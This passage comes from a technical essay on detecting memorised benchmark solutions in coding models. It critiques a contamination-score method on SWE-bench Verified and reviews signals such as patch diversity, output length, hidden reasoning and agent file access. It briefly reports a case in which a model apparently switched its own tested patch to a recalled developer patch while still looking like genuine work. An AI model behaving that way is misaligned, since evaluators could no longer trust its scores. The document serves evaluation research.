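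BLEU usually counts matching runs of up to four tokens, which would give a score of zero here because the patches share no four-token run. Counting only single tokens and pairs is more useful for texts this short. Four of C's five tokens (0.8) and one of its four pairs (0.25) occur in A. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.447, and the penalty for C being shorter than A lowers it to 0.366.

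The weighted similarity is

0.4 × 0.333 + 0.3 × 0.366 + 0.3 × 0.600 = 0.423

The three pairs therefore have similarities of 1, 0.423 and 0.423, which average 0.615. Diversity is 1 − 0.615 = 0.385.

Now suppose that the gold patch is the same as A. The gold similarities are 1, 1 and 0.366, so g is 0.789 and σ is 0.299. The contamination score is

CS = 0.5 × 0.789 + 0.3 × 0.615 + 0.2 × 0.701 = 0.72

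This is a medium score, although the patches are so short and natural that a programmer could easily have written any of them. The three measures also compare only the text of the patches, not what the code does. Patch C returns early when `x` is zero or an empty string, and A does not, which might decide whether the tests pass.

### The results for the nine problems

Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times at temperature 0 on each of nine SWE-bench Verified problems. The figures below come from issue-only mode, and the table lists the problems from highest to lowest contamination score.

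| Problem | Diversity | Gold similarity (g) | σ | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| django-11099 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| astropy-7606 | 0.002 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.641 |
| pytest-7571 | 0.581 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.529 |
| astropy-13236 | 0.451 | 0.297 | 0.023 | 0.509 |
| xarray-3151 | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.129 | 0.457 |
| django-10097 | 0.699 | 0.354 | 0.194 | 0.429 |
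| sklearn-14894 | 0.592 | 0.211 | 0.112 | 0.406 |
| matplotlib-20488 | 0.557 | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.368 |

Three of the scores show how the formula behaves:

- django-11451: 0.5 × 1.000 + 0.3 × 1.000 + 0.2 × 1.000 = 1.000
- astropy-7606: 0.5 × 0.283 + 0.3 × 0.998 + 0.2 × 1.000 = 0.641
- pytest-7571: 0.5 × 0.414 + 0.3 × 0.419 + 0.2 × 0.982 = 0.529

On django-11451, all five patches matched the gold patch, so every term in the score is at its maximum. However, the model could have taken the two added lines from the bug report rather than from memory.

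Of the other two problems, only astropy-7606 is above the cut-off, even though its patches were less close to the gold patch than those for pytest-7571 (0.283 against 0.414). Its higher score is due entirely to repetition. Song thinks the model had memorised some other solution to astropy-7606, perhaps from a discussion of the bug. The numbers are equally consistent with the model repeatedly producing a repair it had worked out itself.

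The σ term contributes very little information. In these results it adds between 0.16 and 0.20 to every score, and it is almost as large when the patches are consistently unlike the gold patch as when they consistently resemble it. For matplotlib-20488, it supplies just over half of the total because all five patches were consistently unlike the gold patch.

Combining the measures into one score also hides useful differences. A problem with identical patches and a gold similarity of 0.28 scores 0.64. A problem with a diversity of 0.40, a gold similarity of 0.56 and a σ of 0.10 gets the same score, even though its patches vary and are much closer to the developers' fix. An evaluator would want to investigate these two problems differently, so it is better to report diversity and gold similarity separately.

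### Why any repeated patch scores highly

If every trial produces the same patch, diversity is 0. Every patch is then equally close to the gold patch, so σ must be 0 too. The formula becomes

CS = 0.5g + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5g

The model gets 0.5 for repeating itself, before the formula takes any account of the gold patch. The formula effectively counts repetition twice, since σ can add nothing once the patches are identical. To reach the cut-off of 0.6, the repeated patch needs a gold similarity of only

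0.5 + 0.5g ≥ 0.6, so g ≥ 0.2

The same calculation for the high cut-off of 0.8 gives g ≥ 0.6.

In the worked example, three copies of patch C would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.366 = 0.68. The formula would flag the model for reciting a solution, even though its patch differs from the gold patch in both text and behaviour.

A gold similarity of 0.2 is a low threshold, because two repairs to the same function are likely to share variable names, keywords and perhaps a whole line. *DDBench* (2026), a test of debugging on distributed systems, compared 204 successful patches with the developers' fixes and found that 160 shared at least one line, but it found no strong evidence of memorisation. A shared line doesn't guarantee a BLEU score of 0.2, but this result shows how much overlap to expect between successful repairs.

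In Song's data, the patches varied on six of the nine problems, and five of those six had an average gold similarity above 0.2. All five would have crossed the cut-off if the model had written one patch of that average similarity five times. Even sklearn-14894, with a gold similarity of 0.211, would have scored 0.606. The cut-off therefore separates these problems almost entirely by whether the model repeated itself rather than by gold similarity.

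A stricter rule would require both low diversity and high similarity to the gold patch, instead of letting one make up for the other. It would no longer count a repeated patch that barely resembles the gold patch as evidence that the model had memorised the gold patch. It would still flag a model that worked out the fix without memorisation if the bug has only one natural repair, so it also needs a comparison with control problems.

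### How post-training narrows a model's answers

The formula's loose standard for repetition matters more because current models repeat themselves for reasons unrelated to any particular problem. A base model only continues text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and give answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. The process usually makes its answers better and less varied.

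*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the loss of diversity at each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data. It sampled 16 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6, across 15 kinds of task, and calculated the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. Song's diversity measure uses the same idea but compares code instead of meaning.

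| Model | Training after the base model | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Examples of reasoning, then preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | The same stages, with broader data and direct answers | 34% |
| RL-Zero models | Reinforcement learning only | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety came from the first stage, when it learned from reasoning written by just two other models. For Instruct, preference learning also removed a large share of the variety. The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but were much less accurate, answering 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

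Diversity fell most on easy tasks with one dominant way of solving them. After the first stage of its post-training, Think kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on harder geometry problems, where it was right half the time. A small, clearly described bug is probably more like a GSM8K problem, so a model could produce near-identical patches for it without having been trained on the fix.

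Part of the loss of diversity occurs because the model makes fewer mistakes, and wrong answers differ from one another more than correct ones do. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, and on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, 38% remained. A stronger model can therefore score lower on diversity than a weaker one just because it fails less often. Comparing only the patches that pass the tests removes this effect when there are enough successful trials.

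Answers can narrow and still differ in their code. Think's correct HumanEval programs had an average syntax-tree distance of 0.53, where 0 means the same structure, so a diversity of exactly 0 over several trials would be unusual for programs like these. It is less surprising for a patch that changes one or two lines, and Song's temperature of 0 makes repetition more likely than the 0.6 used for Think's programs.

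Reinforcement learning on code may reduce diversity more than reinforcement learning on other tasks. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for passing programming tests kept the least diversity, at 88%, while those rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail reward pushes a model towards a smaller set of solutions. Models for repository repair often train on such rewards.

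The narrowing can also spread to problems that the training did not reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers to the training questions, and did so even more for questions the model had not solved. Low variety on a problem therefore doesn't show that the model ever solved it, let alone that it had seen the gold patch.

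When Karouzos and colleagues prevented Think from reasoning before it answered, its accuracy fell by 32 percentage points on HumanEval, but its answers were no more varied. The loss of variety is in the trained model, so an evaluator can't undo it by turning off the model's reasoning.

The choice of measure affects how much narrowing an evaluator sees. In Olmo 3, variety of wording stayed the same or increased while variety of meaning fell. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in mathematics between surface differences and different approaches to a problem. In patches, changes to variable names and comments raise the BLEU and edit-distance parts of Song's diversity, so two models that make the same repair on every trial could receive different diversity scores because one varies the wording of its comments more.

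A fixed cut-off is therefore hard to apply across models. For example, pytest-7571 scored 0.529 with a diversity of 0.581. If gold similarity and σ stayed the same, the score would reach the 0.6 cut-off once diversity fell to 0.345, a drop of about 41%. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct each lost more than 60% of the base model's diversity. The two diversity scales measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a more repetitive model could plausibly reach the cut-off on this problem without recalling anything.

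Karouzos and colleagues also found that a model with low diversity on one task tends to have low diversity on others, so it is better to compare a model's diversity with its own diversity on control problems than with a fixed cut-off. A diversity of 0.05 is weak evidence of memorisation if the model normally scores 0.08, but much stronger evidence if it normally scores 0.60.

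## Reading output length, response time and visible reasoning

Measuring diversity requires several patches for the same problem. Three simpler signals come from a single output: whether the model explains anything before its patch, how many tokens it writes and how long it takes. Song treats these as separate pieces of evidence for recall. In the published data they are nearly the same evidence, and current models hide most of the text needed for the first signal.

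### The rule for visible reasoning

Song's classifier looks at the first 100 tokens of an output and sorts it into one of two classes:

- "No reasoning" means that the output opens with a diff or other patch content and has fewer than 300 tokens in total.
- "Full reasoning" means that it opens with an analytical phrase, such as "Looking at", "The issue is" or "Let me analyze".

The idea is that a model with a memorised fix goes straight to the patch because it has nothing to work out. Song reports that the classifier got all 45 trials right, putting the 15 trials from the three problems with contamination scores above 0.6 in the first class and the 30 from the other six problems in the second.

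"Right" here means that the classifier agreed with the contamination score. Nobody outside Anthropic can check which patches Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised, so the perfect result shows only that the classifier and the score agreed on all 45 outputs. Song acknowledges this circularity and says the classifier needs testing on new problems.

The published labels also don't follow the published rule. Song labels astropy-7606 "no reasoning", but its outputs averaged 473 tokens, and the limit for that class is 300. Its five patches were almost identical, so all five outputs were probably too long. They don't open with analysis either, so under the rule they would belong to neither class, and only the ten Django outputs would count as "no reasoning".

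A model's opening phrase also depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for only a diff, the model will usually leave out its analysis on every problem. Song used the same instructions throughout, so they can't explain the differences between the nine problems, but different instructions could easily explain a difference between two studies.

### Length and time in the nine problems

The table gives Song's averages over five trials. The last column is a prediction from the number of tokens alone.

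| Problem | Song's label | Tokens | Seconds | Predicted seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | No reasoning | 154 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| django-11099 | No reasoning | 256 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| astropy-7606 | No reasoning | 473 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| pytest-7571 | Full reasoning | 1,084 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| astropy-13236 | Full reasoning | 1,156 | 16.8 | 17.5 |
| sklearn-14894 | Full reasoning | 1,164 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
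| matplotlib-20488 | Full reasoning | 1,246 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| django-10097 | Full reasoning | 1,320 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| xarray-3151 | Full reasoning | 1,424 | 21.4 | 21.1 |

The three flagged problems took 5.77 seconds on average, and the other six took 18.45 seconds, 3.2 times as long. Song calls this "independent corroboration" and says it fits the difference between retrieving an answer and computing one.

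The times are not independent of the token counts. The straight line that best fits the nine averages is

seconds = 1.85 + 0.0135 × tokens

and it explains 99% of the variation in time. Each request had a fixed delay of nearly two seconds, after which the model wrote about 74 tokens per second. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token whether it is reciting or composing, so an output that is four times as long takes nearly four times as long to write.

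Any line through two widely separated clusters will fit well, so the high percentage is not conclusive. A better check is to compare the actual times with those predicted from length. If recall made the writing itself faster, the flagged problems should have finished sooner than predicted, but in both groups the actual times average within 0.1 seconds of the prediction. A line fitted to only the six unflagged problems predicts 2.0, 3.6 and 6.9 seconds for the three flagged ones, and all three took longer.

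The token count overlaps with the reasoning label in the same way, because it includes any explanation. An output with no analysis before the patch is short largely because the analysis is missing. All three signals measure how much the model wrote around its patch, so an evaluator who treats them as separate evidence counts the same observation three times.

A model may write a short answer because it remembers the fix or because the fix is easy. When Song ran the patches against the tests, those for the two Django problems with the shortest outputs passed in all ten trials, while those for the other seven problems passed in none of 35. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small reasoning models. On problems with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. *Don't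 Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions led to longer reasoning. Ease does not obviously explain the short outputs for astropy-7606, since none of those patches applied.

### Measuring response time separately from length

Response time could still hold some information once an evaluator has allowed for length, but several other things affect it:

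- Server load. Requests wait in a queue and share chips with other customers' requests, so the same output takes longer at busy times.
- Caching. A provider may keep its calculations for a prompt it has just processed, so later trials with that prompt start sooner. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to Claude's reasoning settings, changing the thinking mode or the effort level can invalidate this stored work.
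- Speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping the ones it accepts. Text that the small model can predict comes out faster.
- Hidden reasoning. The model may spend most of its time on text that the customer never receives.

Of these, speculative decoding matters most because it could create a real link between familiar text and speed. A well-known patch might arrive faster per token than an unusual one, but so might imports, standard error checks and lines copied from the bug report, since a small model can guess those too. Even a clean measurement of speed would therefore show that the text was predictable without showing why.

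An evaluator who wants to use time anyway can improve on a single total:

1. Receive the output as a stream, and record when the first visible text arrived as well as the time to first token and the total time.
2. Take the token count from the provider's billing data, which includes hidden reasoning.
3. Turn caching off where possible. Otherwise, discard the first trial with each prompt, so that the remaining trials all start with the prompt already stored.
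4. Alternate between tested problems and control problems in random order.
5. Fit the line of time against tokens to the control problems only, then see how far each tested output falls from it.

In Song's data, little may be left after the last step. Based on the line through all nine problems, astropy-7606 finished 0.9 seconds sooner than predicted, which could be a trace of recall, but sklearn-14894, which Song classes as genuine reasoning, finished 1.1 seconds sooner. The ordinary scatter is as large as the supposed effect. Token count is usually a better measurement than response time because it does not depend on the state of the server.

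### Hidden and adaptive thinking

The output that Song read included any reasoning that Claude Opus 4.6 put into words, an advantage that is now hard to reproduce. The model's thinking is off unless the request turns it on, and the model does not accept a temperature of 0 with thinking on. Song used a temperature of 0, so thinking must have been off.

Most newer models put their reasoning in a separate block before the answer. Anthropic gives customers only a summary of that reasoning, written by a different model, or an empty block, which is the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

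Suppose such a model thinks for 4,000 tokens and then writes a 150-token diff. The visible output opens with a patch and has fewer than 300 tokens, so Song's rule labels it "no reasoning". The same output fits neither class if we use the billed count of 4,150 tokens. The rule doesn't specify which count to use, because the two counts did not differ in Song's trials.

An evaluator who sees no reasoning therefore has to consider several explanations:

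| Explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| The provider hid the reasoning | Whether the billed tokens far exceed the visible text |
| The request turned thinking off | The settings that the script actually sent |
| The model chose not to think | The thinking-token count, if the provider reports one, together with the settings |
| The agent program forced the model to call a tool | The tool settings, since a forced call on Claude comes with no thinking block |

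A model's choice not to think is the closest of these to what Song had in mind. With adaptive thinking, Claude decides for each request whether to think and for how long. According to AWS's documentation page *Adaptive thinking*, Claude almost always thinks at the default high effort, but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower effort. A missing thinking block may therefore mean that the model treated the problem as simple, which it might do either because it remembers the fix or because the bug is easy, even if new to it. Instructions in the prompt can also change how often Claude thinks, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

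The response alone may not even show whether the model chose whether to think. For *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent test requests to several models and examined the responses. When a response had no thinking block and its thinking-token count was zero or missing, Moon could not tell whether thinking was off or the model had decided not to use it.

Recreating Song's conditions on a current model is often impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to turn thinking off, and may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. From the 21 October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface onward, even Opus 4.6 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so repeating the experiment exactly requires an older version of the interface. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini raise a similar difficulty. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) left them out of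 its analysis of response length because their real reasoning is not public.

The hidden reasoning would have been useful for detecting contamination. Wang and colleagues found that detectors did worse when given only the text after a model's reasoning than when given the whole response.

### Reasoning length on seen and unseen problems

Billing data shows how long a model's reasoning was, even when the text is hidden. Reasoning that is short on a problem from the training data but much longer on a similar new one would be a more useful sign of recall than an answer that lacks an introduction.

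Moon found an example while preparing a study of Claude Sonnet 5's costs, using questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. At low effort, Sonnet answered two questions from the 2025 contest correctly in about 10 billed tokens each, too few to include hidden reasoning. The questions in the same positions in the 2026 contest, held after the model's documented knowledge cutoff, took 755 and 1,627 tokens. The visible answers were still short, so nearly all of the increase was hidden reasoning.

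Moon interprets this as a sign of retrieval and used the 2026 questions for the main study. A difference of 75 to 160 times is large, but it comes from two pairs of questions that share only a position in the contest and may differ in difficulty. The contrast would also be smaller for repository repair, because a model that remembers a patch still has to write it out in full, whereas an AIME answer is a single number. Counting only the thinking tokens, where the provider reports them, would remove the effect of answer length.

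A larger comparison found a gap in the same direction. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model, whose training cutoff was July 2024, on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 and on all 30 from 2025. The model's reasoning reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the older questions and 36.7% of the new ones. The paper instead attributes this gap to the new questions being harder or less familiar. When the model reached a conclusion, it was right on 100% of the 2025 questions and 90.3% of the older ones, so its finished reasoning was no less accurate on the new questions.

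The same paper reports signs of memorised answers among the unfinished attempts. The model got 6.6% of these attempts right on the older questions and none on the 2025 questions. This is weak evidence, because only 19 attempts on the 2025 questions were unfinished. Even if the true rate were still 6.6%, the chance of getting none right would be about 27%.

Familiarity with a type of problem can also shorten reasoning. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length was somewhat related to difficulty on problems close to the training data, but unrelated to it on problems with a different structure. Missing checks for empty values are very common bugs, so a model may need little reasoning to fix one it has not seen before. Control problems should therefore match the tested ones in type as well as difficulty.

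Long reasoning doesn't rule out recall. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reason at length about simple problems, and some that discard a correct answer given in the prompt and start thinking again. A model may likewise keep reasoning when it has recalled the answer from memory.

One way to test whether the reasoning matters is to interrupt it at several points and ask for the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall. The models could often give the right answer from the start, well before their written reasoning indicated one. On harder questions, the reasoning did contribute. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted two small Qwen models on 200 school mathematics problems and found no such early answers, because the models' answers depended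 on the intermediate steps.

For a repair task, the evaluator could interrupt the model before it has examined the faulty code and ask for the patch. If the model can already write the final patch, including details that aren't in the bug report, it probably knew the fix. This works on open models, where the evaluator can write the beginning of the model's reply. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards don't let customers do this, so the nearest substitute is to compare the patches they produce at low and high effort.

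A model that writes a correct patch with no reasoning may have memorised the answer or worked it out without writing anything down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, a 2026 paper on reasoning across languages, makes this distinction and tests for it with a small change to the question that alters the correct answer. For django-11451, an evaluator could change the bug report so that a missing password should raise an error instead of ending the login attempt quietly. A model that still writes the developers' plain `return` is probably repeating a memorised fix.

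A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and an evaluator with full access to the model can check how early in the stack an answer forms. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues) measured which digit each layer favoured as a model was about to answer a mathematics problem. The preference tended to form in earlier layers when the problem was contaminated. On one model, the paper's detector flagged 95.6% of contaminated problems and 5.6% of clean ones.

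The detector did much worse on deliberate contamination. After another model was trained on a set of problems until it could complete 78.5% of the texts exactly, the detector flagged only 45.1% of the problems. The method also relies on numerical answers, so it would need to be redesigned for code patches.

### What the reasoning contains

Where an evaluator can read the reasoning, its content is more useful than its length. In the clearest published example, GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only`, a parameter that the tests for django-14725 require but the task does not state. The parameter stops a set of web forms from creating new records. The model guessed that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and noted that the code it was working on might be older. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1.

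OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes. The name and the approximate version make that very likely, but they do not show that GPT-5.2 remembered the patch, because someone who had read only the release notes would know the name and still have to write the code. Knowing the name could still determine the result, as with `get_annotation` in the pylint task. The recall in this example also happens in the middle of the reasoning, so a check of the opening words would miss it.

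An evaluator can look for similar details in other outputs, such as names, version numbers and expected test behaviour that the model could not have learned from the task. The scale in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* helps to rank them, running from no valid recall, to recall of the affected files or symbols, then the repair's logic, and finally actual patch content or details of the tests. That study questioned models before they had seen the repository. Once a model has the code, naming the right file is weak evidence of memorisation, and the evaluator should first check whether the detail was in anything the model had read.

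A case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is stronger evidence against Song's rule. Anthropic compared the model's patches with the gold patches to look for memorisation. On one problem, the model devised, built and tested its own solution. It seemed to recall the gold patch only at the end, and its final version contained that patch's exact helper functions.

Song argues that a memorised answer is available immediately and so removes the need for analysis. Song allows that a model could learn to write fake reasoning before a recalled patch, but says current models don't do this. Mythos Preview did real work, since it produced and tested a solution. Yet its output would have looked honest by all three signals, with analysis at the start, a long record and a long running time. This one case refutes the rule that recall skips reasoning, but doesn't show how often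 the rule fails.

It also doesn't show whether recall affected the score. The model had already written and tested a solution, which might also have passed the benchmark's hidden tests. But if those tests depended on the names the developers chose, the late change could have turned a failure into a pass.

A model's helper function can match the developer's without having been memorised. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrote insecure code more often when similar code elsewhere in the repository was insecure. When asked to explain their vulnerable code, the agents cited following another part of the repository in 76.5% of cases. Developers also often follow their project's earlier code, so a model and a developer may write the same helper function from the same example. The evaluator should search the repository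 for such an example before attributing the match to memory.

Asking a model where its patch came from is easy, but the answer needs checking. Sun and colleagues had independent evidence for their agents' explanations because they had changed the surrounding code and seen the effect. An outsider has no comparable way to confirm whether a model remembered a fix.

Reasoning can even accompany a recalled answer that is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave eleven models 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The models often reproduced the original puzzle's solution, or an argument for it that did not fit the altered version. In a simpler example from He and colleagues, a model received only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry" and returned the right answer with a full explanation. They take this as direct recall, but the model may have calculated the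 answer, since the keywords almost state the question and the solution only requires dividing 360 by 5.

Evaluators can check whether the model's reasoning leads to its patch. An explanation of a repair should refer to the code the model is working on and account for the choices it made. In the Mythos Preview case, the suspicious part was that the model switched to the developers' version after it had already built and tested its own. An evaluator can look for the same pattern by saving each intermediate patch and comparing it with the gold patch. A sudden move towards the gold patch deserves attention if no failed test or newly opened file explains it.

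## Signs of prior knowledge in an agent's actions

A provider can hide a model's reasoning, but in repository mode the agent's commands normally run on the evaluator's machine, so the evaluator can see which files the agent opened, what it searched for, when it first edited the code and which tests it ran. An agent may skip much of this work because it remembers the fix, or because it knows the project well even though it has never seen the fix. Most of the published evidence concerns knowledge of the project.

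### What a trajectory can show

To spot knowledge that did not come from the task, the evaluator needs a running list of everything the agent has seen, including the bug report, directory listings, search results, error messages and the files it opened. Error messages often contain file paths, so an agent that runs a failing test and then opens the faulty file may have got the path from the message.

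| Signal | What to record | Explanation without recall of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Few searches before the first edit | Searches and file reads up to that point | The agent always edits early |
| Few files opened | Each file whose contents the agent saw | Most fixes change a single file |
| Faulty file reached without a search | Whether its path had appeared in anything the agent had read | The model knows the project's layout |
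| No tests run | Test runs and scripts that reproduce the bug | The agent rarely tests, or the prompt doesn't ask it to |
| A name used before it was seen | The first use of each project name, and where the agent could have read it | The model knows the name from elsewhere in the project |

Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, measured something close to the last signal. They asked agents to prove that programs meet their specifications, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. For every successful proof, they calculated

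share accessed = cited library files that the agent accessed / all cited library files

Across 116 proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 had accessed only 6.1% of the files it cited from Mathlib, a very large public library of mathematics, compared with 62.8% for Aeneas, a more specialised toolkit. Opus evidently knew much of Mathlib from training, but the proofs themselves probably had no published version to recall, since Li and Wang wrote the specifications by hand for their benchmark.

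An evaluator could apply the same idea to the names in a patch. Suppose a patch uses eight names from the project, and the agent had read six of them in the file it edited and one in the bug report. The agent had seen 7/8 of the names (0.875), but the eighth name matters more than the ratio. If that name was in the repository before the fix, the model may just know the project, but knowledge of the old code can't explain a name that the developers introduced with the fix. The `edit_only` parameter in the example from OpenAI is such a name, although the model may have learned it from the release notes.

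### How agents normally behave

These signals need a baseline because agents have strong habits. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, each a model combined with an agent program, on SWE-bench Verified. It classified every step by its action and result, such as a search, a clean edit, an edit with a syntax error or a failed test.

An early first edit is weak evidence of prior knowledge unless it is unusual for that agent, because the timing depended much more on the agent than on the task. Claude 3 Opus, running in the program SWE-agent, started editing at once on every task, however large the fix. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the program OpenHands, waited until about the ninth or tenth step. Agents that waited longer also solved more tasks (correlation 0.68), and Claude 3 Opus solved only 15.1%.

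Agents varied widely in how much they tested. One spent 0.1% of its steps on tests and solved 78.5% of the tasks, while another spent 39.3% and solved 79.2%. Trajectory length is also hard to interpret. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, partly because harder tasks take more steps. A short successful run is therefore to be expected on an easy problem. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average, 44.0 against 39.6.

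Agents also solve many problems after reading very little. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it solved, and at no more than three in 88.0%, though more than 80% of the problems need changes to only one file. The number of files read also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked at an average of 2.2 files per problem and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 17.3, although they solved similar numbers of problems. A fixed cut-off for files opened would therefore mostly separate one model from another rather than identify memorised solutions.

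### Naming the faulty file from the bug report

Researchers have studied going straight to the right file more than the other signals. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) isolated this signal by withholding the repository. They gave ten models only the project's name and the bug report, and asked for the path of the file to change. An answer was correct if it exactly matched any file in the gold patch.

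The models named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest. Liang and colleagues report accuracy of up to 53% on 245 problems from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, although their chart shows 56% for one model. In Verified, 27% of the bug reports contain a file path or an import statement that points to the correct file. The gap remained without such reports, with o3 scoring 70% on Verified and 47% on the outside projects.

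Knowing a project can be enough to name the file that needs fixing. The issue title for django-11451 mentions `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, and Django's default settings list that class by its full import path, `django.contrib.auth.backends.ModelBackend`. A programmer who has used Django could work out the file's path from this without having seen the fix.

To test whether the models had learned about individual problems or only about the projects, Liang and colleagues collected 217 newer problems from the projects in SWE-bench. On their chart, o3 named a correct file for 59% of these, compared with 76% on Verified and 55% on projects outside SWE-bench. If o3 had learned only about Django and the other projects, it should have done about as well on new bugs in them as on Verified. The difference suggests that it had also learned something about the individual problems. But the difference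 could also exist because reviewers had removed vague reports from Verified, or because developers had moved files since o3's training. On problems from the original SWE-bench, which had not been reviewed, o3 scored 69%.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked for the files most likely to need changes, first from the bug report alone and then with a list of the repository's files. They used three sources of problems:

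- SWE-bench Verified, with all 500 problems.
- BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects. They took 100 from each of Ansible, Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain.
- SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new problems. They took 109 from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025.

The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar.

| Problems | Report only: at least one correct file | Report only: all correct files | With file list: at least one | With file list: all |
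|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 65.0% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 12.2% | 68.6% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January | 34.9% | 17.4% | 87.2% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September | 34.0% | 12.0% | 74.0% | 28.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise how often the model's answer contained all the correct files. Given only the report, the model achieved this about five times as often on Verified as on BeetleBox, and they think it probably saw the Verified tasks in training. But finding every file is harder when a fix spans several. With the file list, 68.6% of the BeetleBox answers contained at least one correct file and 21.0% contained all of them. The remaining 47.6% found one correct file but missed another, so at least that share of BeetleBox fixes changed more than one file, compared with fewer than 20% in Verified. Much of the fivefold difference may therefore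 come from the number of files each fix changes.

The columns for at least one correct file give a fairer comparison. From the report alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 38 percentage points better on Verified than on the January problems. When it also had the file list, it did slightly better on the January problems than on Verified. It could usually tell which file a new bug report was about if it knew the files' names. On this measure, most of its advantage on Verified seems to come from knowing the projects' file names.

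### Reproducing the developers' code

Liang and colleagues also tested how much of the repaired code a model could reproduce, because naming the right file is not direct evidence that it knows the repair. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the model to write them from the bug report, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appear in the developers' repaired functions. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer problems from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects.

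Most of that overlap could come from remembering the faulty code, since a patch often changes only a few lines of a function. Liang and colleagues checked this by comparing each answer with both the faulty and the repaired code. On Verified, the Claude models' overlap with the repaired code was roughly two to six percentage points higher than with the faulty code. For OpenAI's models, the difference was generally below two points. On the newer problems, most models' answers were closer to the faulty code. This reversal is better evidence than the 34.9% figure that models had seen the fixes, but the effect is small.

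In a third test, the model saw no bug report and had to continue from only the code before each passage the gold patch changes. The share of Verified problems where the model reproduced at least one repaired passage word for word ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. A model that hasn't been told about a bug can't be trying to fix it, but it may still write the correct line by chance, because correct code is often the most natural continuation and some of the passages are very short. Liang and colleagues report results for this test only on Verified, so they don't show how often such matches occur on unseen problems.

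The newest models in these two studies date from the first half of 2025. Later work finds large differences between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build 186 public software projects from a specification and measures the share of 12-token sequences in the generated code that also appear in the original code. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, and Fable 5 reached 98.38% on one task. Eight other models never exceeded 50%.

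*SWE Atlas* (2026) found much less overlap on tasks that ask agents to reorganise code or write tests. The agents' tests typically shared about 10% of their added lines with the developers' tests. But programmers can write the same test in many ways, so the low overlap doesn't rule out recall of short bug fixes.

Some recent models can evidently write long stretches of a public project's code from memory. Agents built on them may need to read little of that code before changing it, even when the bug is new.

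### Disguising the repository

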